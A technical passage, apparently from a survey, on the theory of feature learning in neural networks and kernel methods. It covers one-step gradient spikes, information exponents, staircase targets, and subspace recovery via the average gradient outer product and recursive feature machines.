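η·μ·aᵢ · (1/n) Σ yⱼxⱼ.

The average of yⱼxⱼ, the simplest of the estimators for multi-index models described earlier, estimates the linear part of the target. Every unit's weights move along the direction of this average, by an amount that depends on the unit's aᵢ. The change to the weight matrix is therefore close to a rank-one matrix, which researchers call a spike.

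How much the spike improves prediction depends on its size. Each wᵢ has length about 1, and if η is of order 1, it moves by only about 1/√N. Ba and colleagues proved that in this case, ridge regression on the new features, fitted to fresh examples, improves on the initial random features but cannot beat the best linear predictor. If η is of order √N, as in the maximal-update scaling, each wᵢ moves by an amount of order 1. For certain targets, the same ridge regression then has a lower error than a large class of fixed kernels can reach. By the degree rule, those kernels can learn only the linear part of the target when n is proportional to d.

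After the step, hidden unit i computes σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢz), where z is the projection of the input onto the new direction. When every cᵢ is tiny, this adds only a small multiple of z to the old feature. When the cᵢ are of order 1 and differ between units, the features are curved functions of z that bend in different places, and a linear readout can combine them into a nonlinear function of z.

### Information exponents and staircases

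The calculation assumes that the target has a linear part. If it has none, the average of yⱼxⱼ contains only noise, and any useful movement in the step comes from weaker terms. A second-degree part moves unit i along Mwᵢ, where M is the average of yⱼ(xⱼxⱼᵀ − I). A random wᵢ overlaps the relevant direction by only about 1/√d, so this movement is √d times smaller than the linear one. In general, the part of degree k contributes a signal of about d^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise in the average has length about √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the noise when n is well above dᵏ.

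The information exponent of a target is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 present in it. For Gaussian inputs, each degree corresponds to a Hermite polynomial, and those of degrees 1, 2 and 3 are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The table shows how the number of examples grows with d for three targets.

| Target | Information exponent | To find the direction in one large step | To fit the target with a fixed kernel | To find the direction with the best known fast method |
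|---|---|---|---|---|
| z + (z³ − 3z) | 1 | d | d³ | d |
| z² − 1 | 2 | d² | d² | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d³ | d³ | d |

Feature learning helps most with the first target. The linear part reveals the direction, so the network then only has to fit a function of one variable, whereas a kernel needs about d³ examples to learn the third-degree term. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural networks can learn representations with gradient descent*, proved a similar result for polynomials with several relevant directions and an informative second-degree part. Because the units start with different weights, the movements Mwᵢ spread over the whole central subspace, and about d² examples are enough whatever the degree of the polynomial.

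The last column of the table shows that the information exponent is not a fundamental limit. If y = z³ − 3z, the label is above 2 exactly when z is above 2, which happens for about 2% of inputs. The average of those inputs points along the relevant direction, so transforming the labels turns a target with exponent 3 into an easy one. Gradient descent can do something similar when it reuses examples. After the first step, the prediction for an example depends on that example's label, so the next gradient contains nonlinear functions of the label. Transforming the labels doesn't help in this way for z², because z and −z have the same label, so the average input is zero for any group of labels.

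With several relevant directions, an easy term can also help with a hard one. Suppose each coordinate is ±1 and the target is

x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3.

Only x1 correlates with the label on its own, so the first steps increase the weights on x1. Once the hidden units respond to x1, the term x1·x2 produces a gradient on the weights on x2, and the weights on x3 then grow in the same way. If the target is x1·x2·x3 alone, there is no such first step, because the gradient on a unit's weight on x1 is proportional to the product of its initial weights on x2 and x3. Each of those weights is about 1/√d, so the product is only about 1/d.

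Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2022) call the first target a merged staircase, meaning that its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. They proved that this property is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn a target by stochastic gradient descent with a number of examples proportional to d. The target x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2·x3 from the opening simulation also has this property, but KRR, which fits each part of a sum separately, cannot take advantage of it.

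### Thresholds for gradient descent

Counting only powers of d leaves out constants that can be large. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate such constants for two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the first layer. They hold the ratio δ = n/d fixed and calculate how large it must be for the network to find the relevant directions.

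The central subspace has an easy part and a hard part. A direction is hard if its coordinate averages to zero for every value of the label, even when the coordinates along the other relevant directions are known. For example, if the target is a typical symmetric function of z1 and z2, then z1 + z2 is easy and z1 − z2 is hard. Fast methods can usually still find hard directions with a number of examples proportional to d.

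A network picks up the easy directions within a fixed number of gradient steps. Montanari and Wang prove that the hard ones remain essentially invisible in the weights after any fixed number of steps, even though the network is already overfitting its training data by then. What happens next depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a single hidden unit, it has the form

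(1/n) Σ gⱼ·xⱼxⱼᵀ,

where gⱼ depends on the label and the current prediction. This is a second-order average like M, with different weights on the examples. If δ is above a threshold, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Moving along that eigenvector lowers the loss, so a tiny initial overlap can grow exponentially and become substantial in about log d steps. Below the threshold there is no such eigenvector.

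For the noise-free target y = z², the best known fast algorithm starts to find the direction at δ = 0.5. The predicted threshold for a single unit with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is about 6.0. It is about 3.6 for an activation that resembles the target by being close to a parabola near zero. At d = 4,000, these ratios correspond to 2,000, 24,000 and 14,400 examples. In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000 and 60 runs per setting, the success rate of gradient descent rose sharply near both predicted thresholds.

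The twelvefold gap for GeLU arises because the loss and activation determine the weights gⱼ, which are not the best ones for finding the direction. The starting point also matters, as the GeLU unit needed only about a fifth as many examples when Montanari and Wang started it from the output of the best spectral method. Early overfitting also seems to hurt, since the calculated threshold rises from 4.35 at the random starting point to 5.85 after ten steps.

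The results about the Hessian are theorems, but extending them to long training runs is a hypothesis, which the simulations support. The calculation also predicts slow learning just above the threshold, where the useful eigenvalue is barely separated from the others. At d = 5,000, the GeLU unit learned the direction after about 300 steps with δ = 10 and about 100 steps with δ = 15.

### How far features move and how much they help

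In all of these examples the features move towards something useful, so it is tempting to treat the amount of movement as a measure of how well a network has learned. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, argue that it is not one. They distinguish feature-learning strength, which is how far the features moved, from feature quality, which is how much the new features lower test error. For quality they use the feature-learning gap,

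Δ(m) = (test error of the initial tangent kernel) − (test error of the trained network),

with both methods fitted to the same m examples. One of their measures of strength is 1 minus the centred alignment between the tangent kernels before and after training.

On merged-staircase and multi-index targets, the network's error drops below the kernel's at around a thousand examples and is orders of magnitude lower beyond that. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and its tangent kernel had similar errors up to about ten thousand examples.

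Göring and colleagues then trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no relation to the inputs, so there is nothing to learn that could help on new data. If strength reflected quality, it should be much lower for shuffled labels than for true ones. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was about the same. A second measure, the number of last-layer features that account for 95% of the network's output, did not separate true from shuffled labels either, on CIFAR-10 or on staircase targets.

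The one-step formula helps explain this. With shuffled labels, the average of yⱼxⱼ is pure noise, but its length is not zero. If y = z and n = d, it is about 70% as long as the average for the true labels. The features therefore move a comparable distance in the first step, but in a direction that is useless for new inputs.

One comparison did make strength look promising as a measure. On a staircase target, with about 3,000 examples or more, the tangent kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones. But when Göring and colleagues set γ = 0.01, the difference disappeared, and they report that the test error was largely unaffected. This test is harder to interpret than the one with shuffled labels, because the paper also describes the learning curves for true and shuffled labels as indistinguishable at γ = 0.01, which does not fit well with an unchanged test error. A network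 that had really become lazy should also have lost its large advantage over the kernel. The features may still have moved in a few important directions, which an alignment score averaged over the whole kernel would hardly register. In that case, the test shows a weakness of this measure of strength and is weaker evidence about whether features need to move.

Measures of how a layer divides its space between features can also mislead. With 20,000 examples of a staircase function, a network trained on true labels had a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and one trained on shuffled labels had a loss of 6.4. Yet only the network trained on shuffled labels had a last layer with a few prominent features and many near zero, the pattern researchers usually associate with feature learning.

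Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, an October 2026 paper, describe a case where the effect of the movement on predictions has an exact formula. They take one gradient step in a very wide network without nonlinearities. If K is the initial kernel matrix on the training inputs, the kernel of layer ℓ becomes

K + s·(Ky)(Ky)ᵀ, with s proportional to η²·ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6.

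The step adds a spike in the direction of the labels, and the spike is stronger in deeper layers, with a depth factor of 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 14 in the third. However strong the spike is, kernel ridge regression (KRR) with the new kernel gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant c ≥ 1. With no ridge penalty, c equals 1 and the predictions do not change.

Rescaling can still help. A ridge penalty shrinks predictions, which increases bias by making them too small on average but reduces variance by making them less sensitive to noise in the training set. When the penalty is small, the gradient step partly undoes this shrinkage, so it lowers the bias and raises the variance. Whether this reduces the total error depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that if the inputs vary equally in all directions, no combination of step size and penalty beats ordinary ridge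 regression with the best penalty.

The step can have an advantage if the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target depends on that direction. Suppose there is one example for every five input dimensions, and this direction has 11 times the variance of the others. The theorem then guarantees an advantage when the squared alignment between the direction and the target, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. Fixed kernels do well on images under a similar condition, where high-variance directions also carry the signal.

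### When learned features do worse

Learned features can also be worse than the ones a network started with. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini and colleagues, 2022) examines why feature learning helps convolutional networks classify images but hurts fully connected networks on the same images. They propose that feature learning tends to produce a sparse representation, built from a small number of directions. This helps when the target depends on few directions, but makes the predictor too rough when the target varies smoothly over many. They calculated how the error falls with more data for smooth random functions on a sphere, and found that methods with fixed features generalized better. For images, they found that learned features made the predictors of fully connected networks less smooth under small deformations of the picture, which they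 consider a plausible cause of the lower accuracy.

Features can also suit the training task so closely that their quality for related tasks falls. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 at many settings of the output scale. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last layer to classify CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred other classes. As training became richer, accuracy kept improving on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images. The CIFAR-100 probes also improved at first, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the richest settings.

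Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, published in October 2026, found a related trade-off in in-context learning, where a pretrained model works out a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. In their experiment, each task has its own hidden direction a, and the label is always the same function of the projection z of the input onto a:

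y = (√3/2)·z + (√2/4)·(z² − 1).

The prompt contains examples of one task, followed by a new input whose label the model has to predict. Both models have a single linear attention layer, which multiplies the new input by a trained matrix W and then by an average over the prompt's examples. The kernel learner first converts every input x into a fixed list h(x) of first- and second-degree features, and predicts h(x)ᵀW·(average of yⱼh(xⱼ)). The feature learner uses the raw inputs and applies a learned function g at the end, predicting g(xᵀW·(average of yⱼxⱼ)). With 32 input dimensions, h(x) has 559 entries, so W has about 312,000 parameters in the kernel learner, compared with 1,024 in the feature learner.

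The training prompts came from a pool of only 24 tasks, and each contained 1,024 examples. The labels had variance 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

| Training prompts | Learner | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | kernel | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| 36,864 | feature | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 1,200,000 | kernel | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| 1,200,000 | feature | 0.046 | 0.354 |

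With enough prompts, the kernel learner memorizes the 24 training tasks better than the feature learner does, but it does much worse on new tasks. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to the kernel learner's larger number of parameters, which lets it fit the training tasks closely but means it would need more varied tasks to generalize. More prompts from the same pool would hardly help, because even with unlimited prompts its predicted error on new tasks is 0.671, compared with 0.357 for the feature learner. When the pool of tasks is larger, the kernel learner no longer memorizes better.

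The number of examples needed in a prompt follows the pattern of the degree rule. The kernel learner needs about dᵏ examples to use the degree-k part of the target, while the feature learner needs about d to use the parts of every degree. For this target, with many dimensions, unlimited training data and ten examples per dimension in each prompt, the formulas of Gu and colleagues give an error of 0.34 for the kernel learner and 0.14 for the feature learner.

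These results depend on the favourable assumptions that all tasks share one function of z, which g can learn during pretraining, and that this function has a linear part, so the average of yⱼxⱼ points towards a. The feature learner is also less flexible about prompt length than the kernel learner, which always benefits from longer prompts. The feature learner's function g suits the amount of noise in prompts of the training length, so its error can rise when test prompts are much longer.

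### Two regimes or a continuum

Yang and Hu's theorem strictly separates the two regimes, but only for infinitely wide networks. At any finite width, the scale γ can take any value, and the kernel can change by 1%, by half or many times over, so the regimes are two ends of a continuum.

Two networks can both be rich and still organize their features differently, so a single scale from lazy to rich does not fully describe feature learning. Chou and colleagues treat the representations of all images in a class as a cloud of points and measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. Their measure, manifold capacity, is high if the clouds remain separable after a random projection to few dimensions. In two-layer networks, moderately rich training lowered the clouds' dimension and made them smaller relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. Even richer training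 lowered the dimension further but increased the clouds' relative size.

How much a network changes during training also depends on its initial weights. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on tasks from neuroscience, and varied the rank of the initial weight matrix. Networks with low-rank initial weights changed more, so they were richer by the usual measures. But all the networks ended with about the same capacity, and the low-rank ones changed more because they started with less. Measures of change alone don't show this difference in starting capacity, just as they don't show how well a fixed kernel suits its task.

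A network's behaviour can also change during training. An earlier hypothesis held that networks learn features in a short first phase and are effectively lazy afterwards. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, tested this on image classifiers by following the tangent kernel through training. The kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps and then slowed, as the hypothesis predicts, but it did not stop changing. Its distance from its state at a reference point later in training grew and then levelled off, which suggests that the kernel kept moving within a narrow region. Zhou and colleagues call this the cone effect.

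To test whether the kernel's late movement matters, Zhou and colleagues switched networks from ordinary to linearized training, which keeps the kernel fixed, at different points in a 10,000-step run. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, and the benefit was especially clear after step 2,000. The kernel moves little in the slow phase, but that movement still improves accuracy, so the phase is not effectively lazy. Not all training follows this pattern, and they also show a case in which the kernel kept changing throughout with no clear division into phases.

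## Recovering the relevant directions before the target can be predicted

A fixed-kernel predictor does not learn features, but the gradients of its fitted function can still show which input directions matter. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a class of multi-index models, these gradients recover the whole central subspace from far fewer examples than kernel ridge regression (KRR) needs to predict the target.

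### The average gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast a prediction changes with each of the d input coordinates. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a predictor f over n inputs is the d × d matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average squared slope of the prediction along v. The diagonal entries of M are therefore the coordinate scores from the opening simulation, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the prediction changes most steeply.

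If f is the true target h(Ux), the chain rule gives ∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇h(Ux). Averaging over all inputs, with z = Ux, turns the AGOP into

M = Uᵀ · E[∇h(z)∇h(z)ᵀ] · U.

Every gradient is a combination of the rows of U, so M is zero along any direction perpendicular to the central subspace. The range of M is the whole subspace if the r × r matrix in the middle is invertible. This matrix is singular only if h never changes along some direction, in which case the model can be written without that direction.

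The AGOP of a fitted predictor describes that predictor, which may differ from the target. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it was right on about 91% of test images. Its AGOP put the most weight on the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips lowered accuracy by about 4%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by about 27%, to little better than chance. The AGOP had correctly shown that the network relied mostly on the eyes, even though the target depends on the lips. The AGOP of a poor fit can therefore recover the central subspace only if its leading directions are nearly the same as those of the true target's AGOP.

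### The theorem and its conditions

In the theorem, every input has d independent coordinates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is h(Ux) plus Gaussian noise, where h is a polynomial. The degree of h and the number of relevant directions, r, stay fixed as d grows. KRR uses a kernel of the form g(x·x′/d), such as the exponential kernel, and n = d^(p+δ) examples, where p is a whole number and 0 < δ < 1. The estimate of the central subspace is the span of the r leading eigenvectors of the fitted predictor's AGOP. Zhu and colleagues prove that the sine of the largest principal angle between this estimate and the true subspace tends to zero as d grows, under two conditions.

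One is that every relevant direction must be visible at degree p. Let h≤p be the part of h with Hermite terms up to degree p, and let

Σₚ = E[∇h≤p(z)∇h≤p(z)ᵀ]

for Gaussian z. The smallest eigenvalue of Σₚ must stay above a positive constant. If p = 1, h≤p is linear and has the same gradient everywhere, so Σₚ has rank one. A target with two or more relevant directions therefore needs p of at least 2, which means more than d² examples.

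The other condition is that no single coordinate carries too much of the subspace. The coherence μ(U) is d/r times the largest squared length of a column of U. It equals 1 when the subspace is spread evenly over all coordinates and d/r when the subspace contains a coordinate axis. The condition requires μ(U) to grow more slowly than d^(1/2+δ/4). A weighted sum of many ±1 coordinates is nearly Gaussian, but a single coordinate isn't, and this can change the degree of a term. For example, the fourth Hermite polynomial, He4(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, equals −2 whenever z is +1 or −1, so it is a constant if z is a single coordinate.

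The target in the opening simulation depends on three coordinate axes, so it violates this condition, but a separate theorem about coordinate scores covers it. The inputs are restricted to ±1 because the proof needs approximations of the kernel matrix that are only partly worked out for Gaussian inputs.

### The proof in four steps

The proof begins with the degree rule, under which the KRR predictor converges to f≤p, the part of the target with degree at most p.

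The next step is to show that the predictor's gradients converge too. This doesn't follow from the first step, because two functions can have nearly the same values and very different slopes, and a KRR predictor that almost fits noisy labels can bend sharply near its training inputs. But the slope of a kernel predictor has an explicit formula. If the predictor is Σ aᵢg(x·xᵢ/d), its derivative with respect to coordinate j is

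(1/d) Σ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ/d) xᵢⱼ,

which is again a weighted sum of similarities, with g′ in place of g. Zhu and colleagues expand these sums into polynomials and show that the AGOP of the fit differs from that of f≤p by an error of order

(d^(−δ/2) + d^(−(1−δ)/2)) · (E[f²] + noise variance),

plus terms that depend on the coherence. The d^(−δ/2) term shrinks as n grows and reflects the difficulty of estimating the coefficients up to degree p. The d^(−(1−δ)/2) term comes from the terms of degree p + 1 and above, which start to interfere as n approaches d^(p+1).

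Comparing ±1 inputs with Gaussian inputs then shows that the AGOP of f≤p is close to UᵀΣₚU, with an error of order μ(U)/d. The range of UᵀΣₚU is exactly the central subspace.

UᵀΣₚU has r eigenvalues of at least some s > 0, and its other eigenvalues are zero. Suppose the AGOP of the fit differs from it by at most Δ, where Δ < s/4. No eigenvalue can move by more than Δ, so the r leading ones stay above 3s/4 and the others stay below s/4. The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on how errors in a matrix rotate its eigenvectors, then bounds the sine of the largest principal angle between the two leading r-dimensional eigenspaces by 2Δ/s. The part of the target above degree p affects this bound only through Δ, so it can be as large as the rest of the target.

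### A worked target in 100 dimensions

One of the targets that Zhu and colleagues simulate has a single relevant direction u, with z = u·x and

h(z) = z + He4(z)/√24.

For Gaussian z, He4(z) has variance 24, so each of the two terms has variance 1. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, p is 1 and δ is ½. KRR then learns most of the linear term and almost none of the fourth-degree one, so its test error can't fall much below 1, out of a total variance of 2. To fit the fourth-degree term, KRR needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million.

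At this sample size the predictor is close to a linear function w·x, so its AGOP is close to wwᵀ, whose leading eigenvector points along w. The fourth-degree term is uncorrelated with the linear one, so it acts like label noise of variance 1. By a rough calculation, this noise gives w an error of length about √(d/n) = 0.32, so the sine of the angle between w and u is about 0.3. The error in w also raises the test error by about 0.1, to about 1.1.

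Given w, an analyst could project new inputs onto it and fit a fourth-degree polynomial in that single variable, which has only five coefficients. Zhu and colleagues suggest this two-stage method but prove nothing about its second stage. For Gaussian inputs, if the angle between w and the true direction has a sine of 0.3, the projection retains about 91% of the linear term's variance and 68% of the fourth-degree term's, so the test error would fall from about 1.1 to about 0.4. With 10,000 examples, the sine would be about 0.1 and the two-stage error around 0.05, while KRR alone would still have an error of about 1.

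The theorem guarantees nothing at this size. With d = 100 and δ = ½, d^(−δ/2) and d^(−(1−δ)/2) are both about 0.32. If we set the unknown constants to 1 and ignore the coherence terms, the paper's final bound on the sine is about 5, which rules nothing out because a sine can't exceed 1. Under the same assumptions, the bound would become informative only above roughly 65,000 dimensions.

The evidence at practical sizes therefore comes from simulations. Zhu and colleagues used d = 100, label noise with variance 0.01, and 10 trials per setting. They tested this target and the two-direction target z1·z2 + ½(z1² − 1)(z2² − 1) described earlier. For both targets, the principal angle shrank as n grew and became small while the test error was still large. They saw the same pattern with Gaussian inputs, the Laplace kernel, and directions that involved only about 4 of the 100 coordinates. Those directions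 violate the coherence condition, so the condition seems stricter than necessary.

The recovered AGOP has the correct range, but its magnitude is off. In the one-direction example, the true target's AGOP has an eigenvalue of 5, with 1 from the linear term and 4 from the fourth-degree term. At n = 1,000 the predictor has only the linear term, so the leading eigenvalue of its AGOP should be about 1.

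### Two targets for which it fails

If the linear term is missing, the target is He4(z)/√24. Its components at degrees 1 to 3 are tiny and vanish as d grows. The KRR predictor stays close to zero, and the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP are mostly noise. Prediction and recovery of the direction both take roughly d⁴ examples, so the gap between them largely disappears.

The target z1 + He4(z2)/√24 is more misleading because its linear term depends on u1, but u2 appears only at degree 4. The AGOP has one clear eigenvalue, and a method that extracts two directions returns u1 and an essentially random one, so the largest principal angle stays near 90 degrees.

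With 1,000 examples, this target gives almost the same results as the first one. Both have a test error of about 1.1 and an AGOP with a single large eigenvalue, so an analyst can't determine from either result whether the subspace is complete. The analyst can check with the two-stage method, by projecting onto the recovered direction and fitting a polynomial there. The error then falls to about 0.4 for the first target but stays at about 1.1 for this one.

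The table gives orders of magnitude from the degree rule for d = 100.

| Target | Examples for all directions to show in the AGOP | Examples for KRR to fit the target |
|---|---|---|
| z1 + He4(z1)/√24 | 100 | 100 million |
| z1·z2 + ½(z1² − 1)(z2² − 1) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| He4(z1)/√24 | 100 million | 100 million |
| z1 + He4(z2)/√24 | 100 million | 100 million |

Some of these thresholds may be too high. KRR recovers a share of about n/d^(p+1) = d^(δ−1) of each coefficient of degree p + 1, and these terms enter the AGOP with the square of that share, d^(2δ−2). In their 2025 paper on coordinate scores, Zhu and colleagues show that the scores of irrelevant coordinates are only of order 1/d. A coordinate that first appears at degree p + 1 therefore stands out once d^(2δ−2) exceeds 1/d, which happens when δ is above ½. This means that coordinates of degree k stand out at about d^(k−½)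 examples, a factor of √d fewer than KRR needs to fit the terms that contain them. It also explains why the three coordinates in the opening simulation stood out at about d^0.6 examples, too few to fit even the linear part. No theorem yet establishes the same advantage for general directions.

### Recursive feature machines

The recursive feature machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, uses the AGOP to improve the kernel. It keeps a matrix M, which starts as the identity, and repeats two steps:

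1. Fit a kernel predictor with the kernel K(x, x′) = g(xᵀMx′/d).
2. Compute the AGOP of this predictor and use it as the new M.

This is the same as applying the original kernel to the transformed inputs M^(1/2)x, so each update stretches the inputs along the directions to which the previous predictor was most sensitive. The original version used a Laplace kernel. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes a common variant that raises the AGOP to a power, usually ½. The version that Zhu and colleagues analyse adds a small multiple ηI of the identity to the AGOP, to guard against losing a direction permanently, and rescales M so that its trace is always d.

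Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the algorithm because they saw a similar pattern in neural networks. They found that, for a layer with weight matrix W in a trained fully connected network, WᵀW is close to proportional to the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input. Across 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They proved the relationship only in restricted settings, such as a single gradient step from zero weights. On the same 121 tasks, RFMs had an average accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the Laplace kernel without feature learning.

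Under the conditions of the May 2026 theorem, one update multiplies the relevant part z of the input by approximately

√(Σₚ/η + I)

and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. If κ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σₚ, every relevant direction therefore grows by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η). A smaller η gives a stronger stretch, but η has to exceed the error in the AGOP, or the update will also stretch some irrelevant directions. For the worked target with n = 1,000, this means an η of about 0.32, and the relevant direction grows by a factor of about two.

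Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the second fit then behaves as if the inputs had only d√η dimensions, by analogy with the effective dimension of inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. In the example this is about 56 dimensions instead of 100, so the fourth-degree term would take 56⁴, or about 10 million, examples instead of 100 million. That is still far more than 1,000, so even if the conjecture is right, one update of this size isn't enough. In the simulations, up to five updates substantially reduced both the test error and the principal angle. No theorem explains the later updates for nonlinear targets of this general kind.

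Much more is known when the relevant directions are coordinate axes. Zhu and colleagues studied this case in 2025 with an algorithm called iteratively reweighted kernel machines. The algorithm keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP, so it rescales each coordinate separately, and it draws new examples for every fit. They proved that if every relevant coordinate appears in the part of the target up to degree p, the second fit learns the entire target as d grows. For x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2·x3, slightly more than d examples per fit are enough.

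The coordinate version allows a stronger claim because its safeguard can be much smaller. Irrelevant coordinates have scores of order 1/d, so a safeguard of d^(−0.9) still exceeds them and reduces the effective dimension from d to d^0.1. For general directions, the proven bound on the AGOP's error is no smaller than about d^(−1/4), and the safeguard must be larger than that.

Repeated reweighting can also find coordinates that the first fit misses. In a simulation with d = 500, the target was

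x1 + x2 + x1·x2·x3 + x1·x2·x3·x4.

With the number of examples close to d throughout, KRR first identified only x1 and x2. Once the algorithm had scaled those two up, it identified x3 and then x4. Unlike the kernel in ordinary KRR, the second kernel depends on the labels through the first fit, so learning an easy term can help the algorithm learn a harder one, as it does for gradient descent on staircase targets.

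Abbe and colleagues define the leap complexity of such a staircase as the smallest k for which its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most k new coordinates. Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of rounds, each with slightly more than d^(k−½) examples, is enough to learn the target. For k = 1, this is √d times fewer examples than in the known guarantee for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and for larger k it is √d times more. Reweighting would not help with targets like x1 + x2·x3·x4·x5 or z1 + He4(z2)/√24, because scaling up the first coordinate does not make the other term easier to detect.

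The mechanism is simplest in the linear case. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) assume in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* that the labels are y = Ex plus noise, where E is a low-rank matrix. With unlimited data, the first update identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights of the directions within it. If a relevant direction has strength 1, the ridge penalty is 0.1 and the safeguard is 0.0001, their formula gives a squared feature weight after one update of about 0.91 for the relevant direction and 0.01 for an irrelevant one. Further updates lower the relevant direction's value to about 0.90.

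With n examples, the error in the features stays of order √(d/n) at every iteration, even though the algorithm reuses the same data each time. This is reassuring about the original RFM. But in this case the predictor learns the target at the same rate. The gap between recovering directions and predicting labels arises only when the target has a part that the first fit can't learn.

### Other ways to find the subspace

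Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as sufficient dimension reduction. Cheng and colleagues trace the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to papers by Härdle and Stoker in 1989 and by Hristache and colleagues in 2001. The 1989 paper's average-derivative method averages the gradients themselves, so it gives a single direction and misses any direction along which the slope averages to zero. Averaging outer products avoids this cancellation. For z1·z2, the average gradient is zero, but the AGOP has eigenvalue 1 in both directions.

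Many of the older methods estimate gradients locally, by fitting a plane to the examples near each point. In 100 dimensions there are hardly any nearby examples, since two random ±1 inputs differ in about half of their coordinates. KRR instead fits one function to all the data, and the theorem only requires that function to be accurate on the low-degree part. Alternating between learning the regression function and estimating its gradient also predates RFM. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point to an earlier estimator for multi-index models that did this with local smoothing.

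Another approach is to learn the transformation and the predictor together. In *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) minimised the KRR objective over both a function f and a matrix U, with predictions f(Ux). They proved that with a small enough ridge penalty, the best U keeps exactly the relevant subspace, and that with enough data its rank equals the true dimension, even though the objective doesn't penalise rank. An older method, kernel dimension reduction, requires the user to set the rank in advance. In an experiment with 50 coordinates, 300 examples and two relevant directions, U usually had rank 2 or less for many values of the penalty. The theorem assumes that d stays fixed while n grows, so it doesn't establish how many examples a high-dimensional problem needs. It also applies to the global minimum, which an optimiser may not find.

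Spectral estimators skip the predictor altogether. They form a matrix

(1/n) Σ T(yᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where T is some function of the label, and take its leading eigenvectors. For Gaussian inputs, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, locate the exact ratio n/d at which an informative eigenvalue separates from the rest. They allow T to produce small matrices as well as numbers, and prove that the best choice of T reaches the same threshold as approximate message passing, the best known fast algorithm for this problem. Just above the threshold, the estimate has only some fixed overlap with the true subspace, which is a weaker result than a principal angle that tends to zero.

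These methods can transform the labels, as in the earlier example of z³ − 3z, so they can succeed where the AGOP of a KRR predictor fails. If y = He4(z) without noise, and T equals 1 for labels above 3 and 0 otherwise, then T keeps only the inputs with z² above 6. Among these inputs, z² averages about 7.8, while the average square along any perpendicular direction is still 1, so u becomes the leading eigenvector with a number of examples proportional to d instead of d⁴.

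The drawback is that the analyst has to choose T, and the optimal choice depends on r and on how the labels depend on z, which are usually unknown. KRR can be run without knowing either, but the analyst still needs r, or a clear gap in the eigenvalues, to decide how many eigenvectors of the AGOP to keep.

In *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) apply the simplest choice, T(y) = y, layer by layer. Their method projects the data onto the leading eigenvectors, passes the result through a random nonlinear map to create new features, and repeats the procedure on those. They derive it as an approximation to gradient descent from very small initial weights. In classifying CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles, it had a lower test error than layerwise gradient descent when there was little data and training was short. The random maps let a later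 layer find structure that has a high degree in the raw inputs but a low degree in the new features. A single AGOP with respect to the raw inputs has no such later layer.

### Why the predictor does not use the directions it reveals

The theorem is less surprising when there is only one relevant direction, because linear regression on the target in the worked example also finds u. The linear term's coefficients are the entries of u, and KRR does essentially the same as linear regression when n is between d and d². The theorem is more novel when there are several relevant directions, because no single coefficient vector contains them all and the gradients have to vary from input to input.

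It is still odd that KRR can estimate u well and yet fail to predict the fourth-degree term, which depends on nothing else. The reason is that the kernel treats the coefficients of different products as unrelated. On ±1 inputs, the term He4(u·x)/√24 consists almost entirely of products of four different coordinates, and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ is

√24 · uᵢuⱼuₖuₗ.

There are 3,921,225 such coefficients when d = 100, and the 100 entries of u determine all of them. KRR has rough estimates of those entries after 1,000 examples. But it cannot multiply them together, so it has to estimate each of the 3.9 million coefficients from the data.

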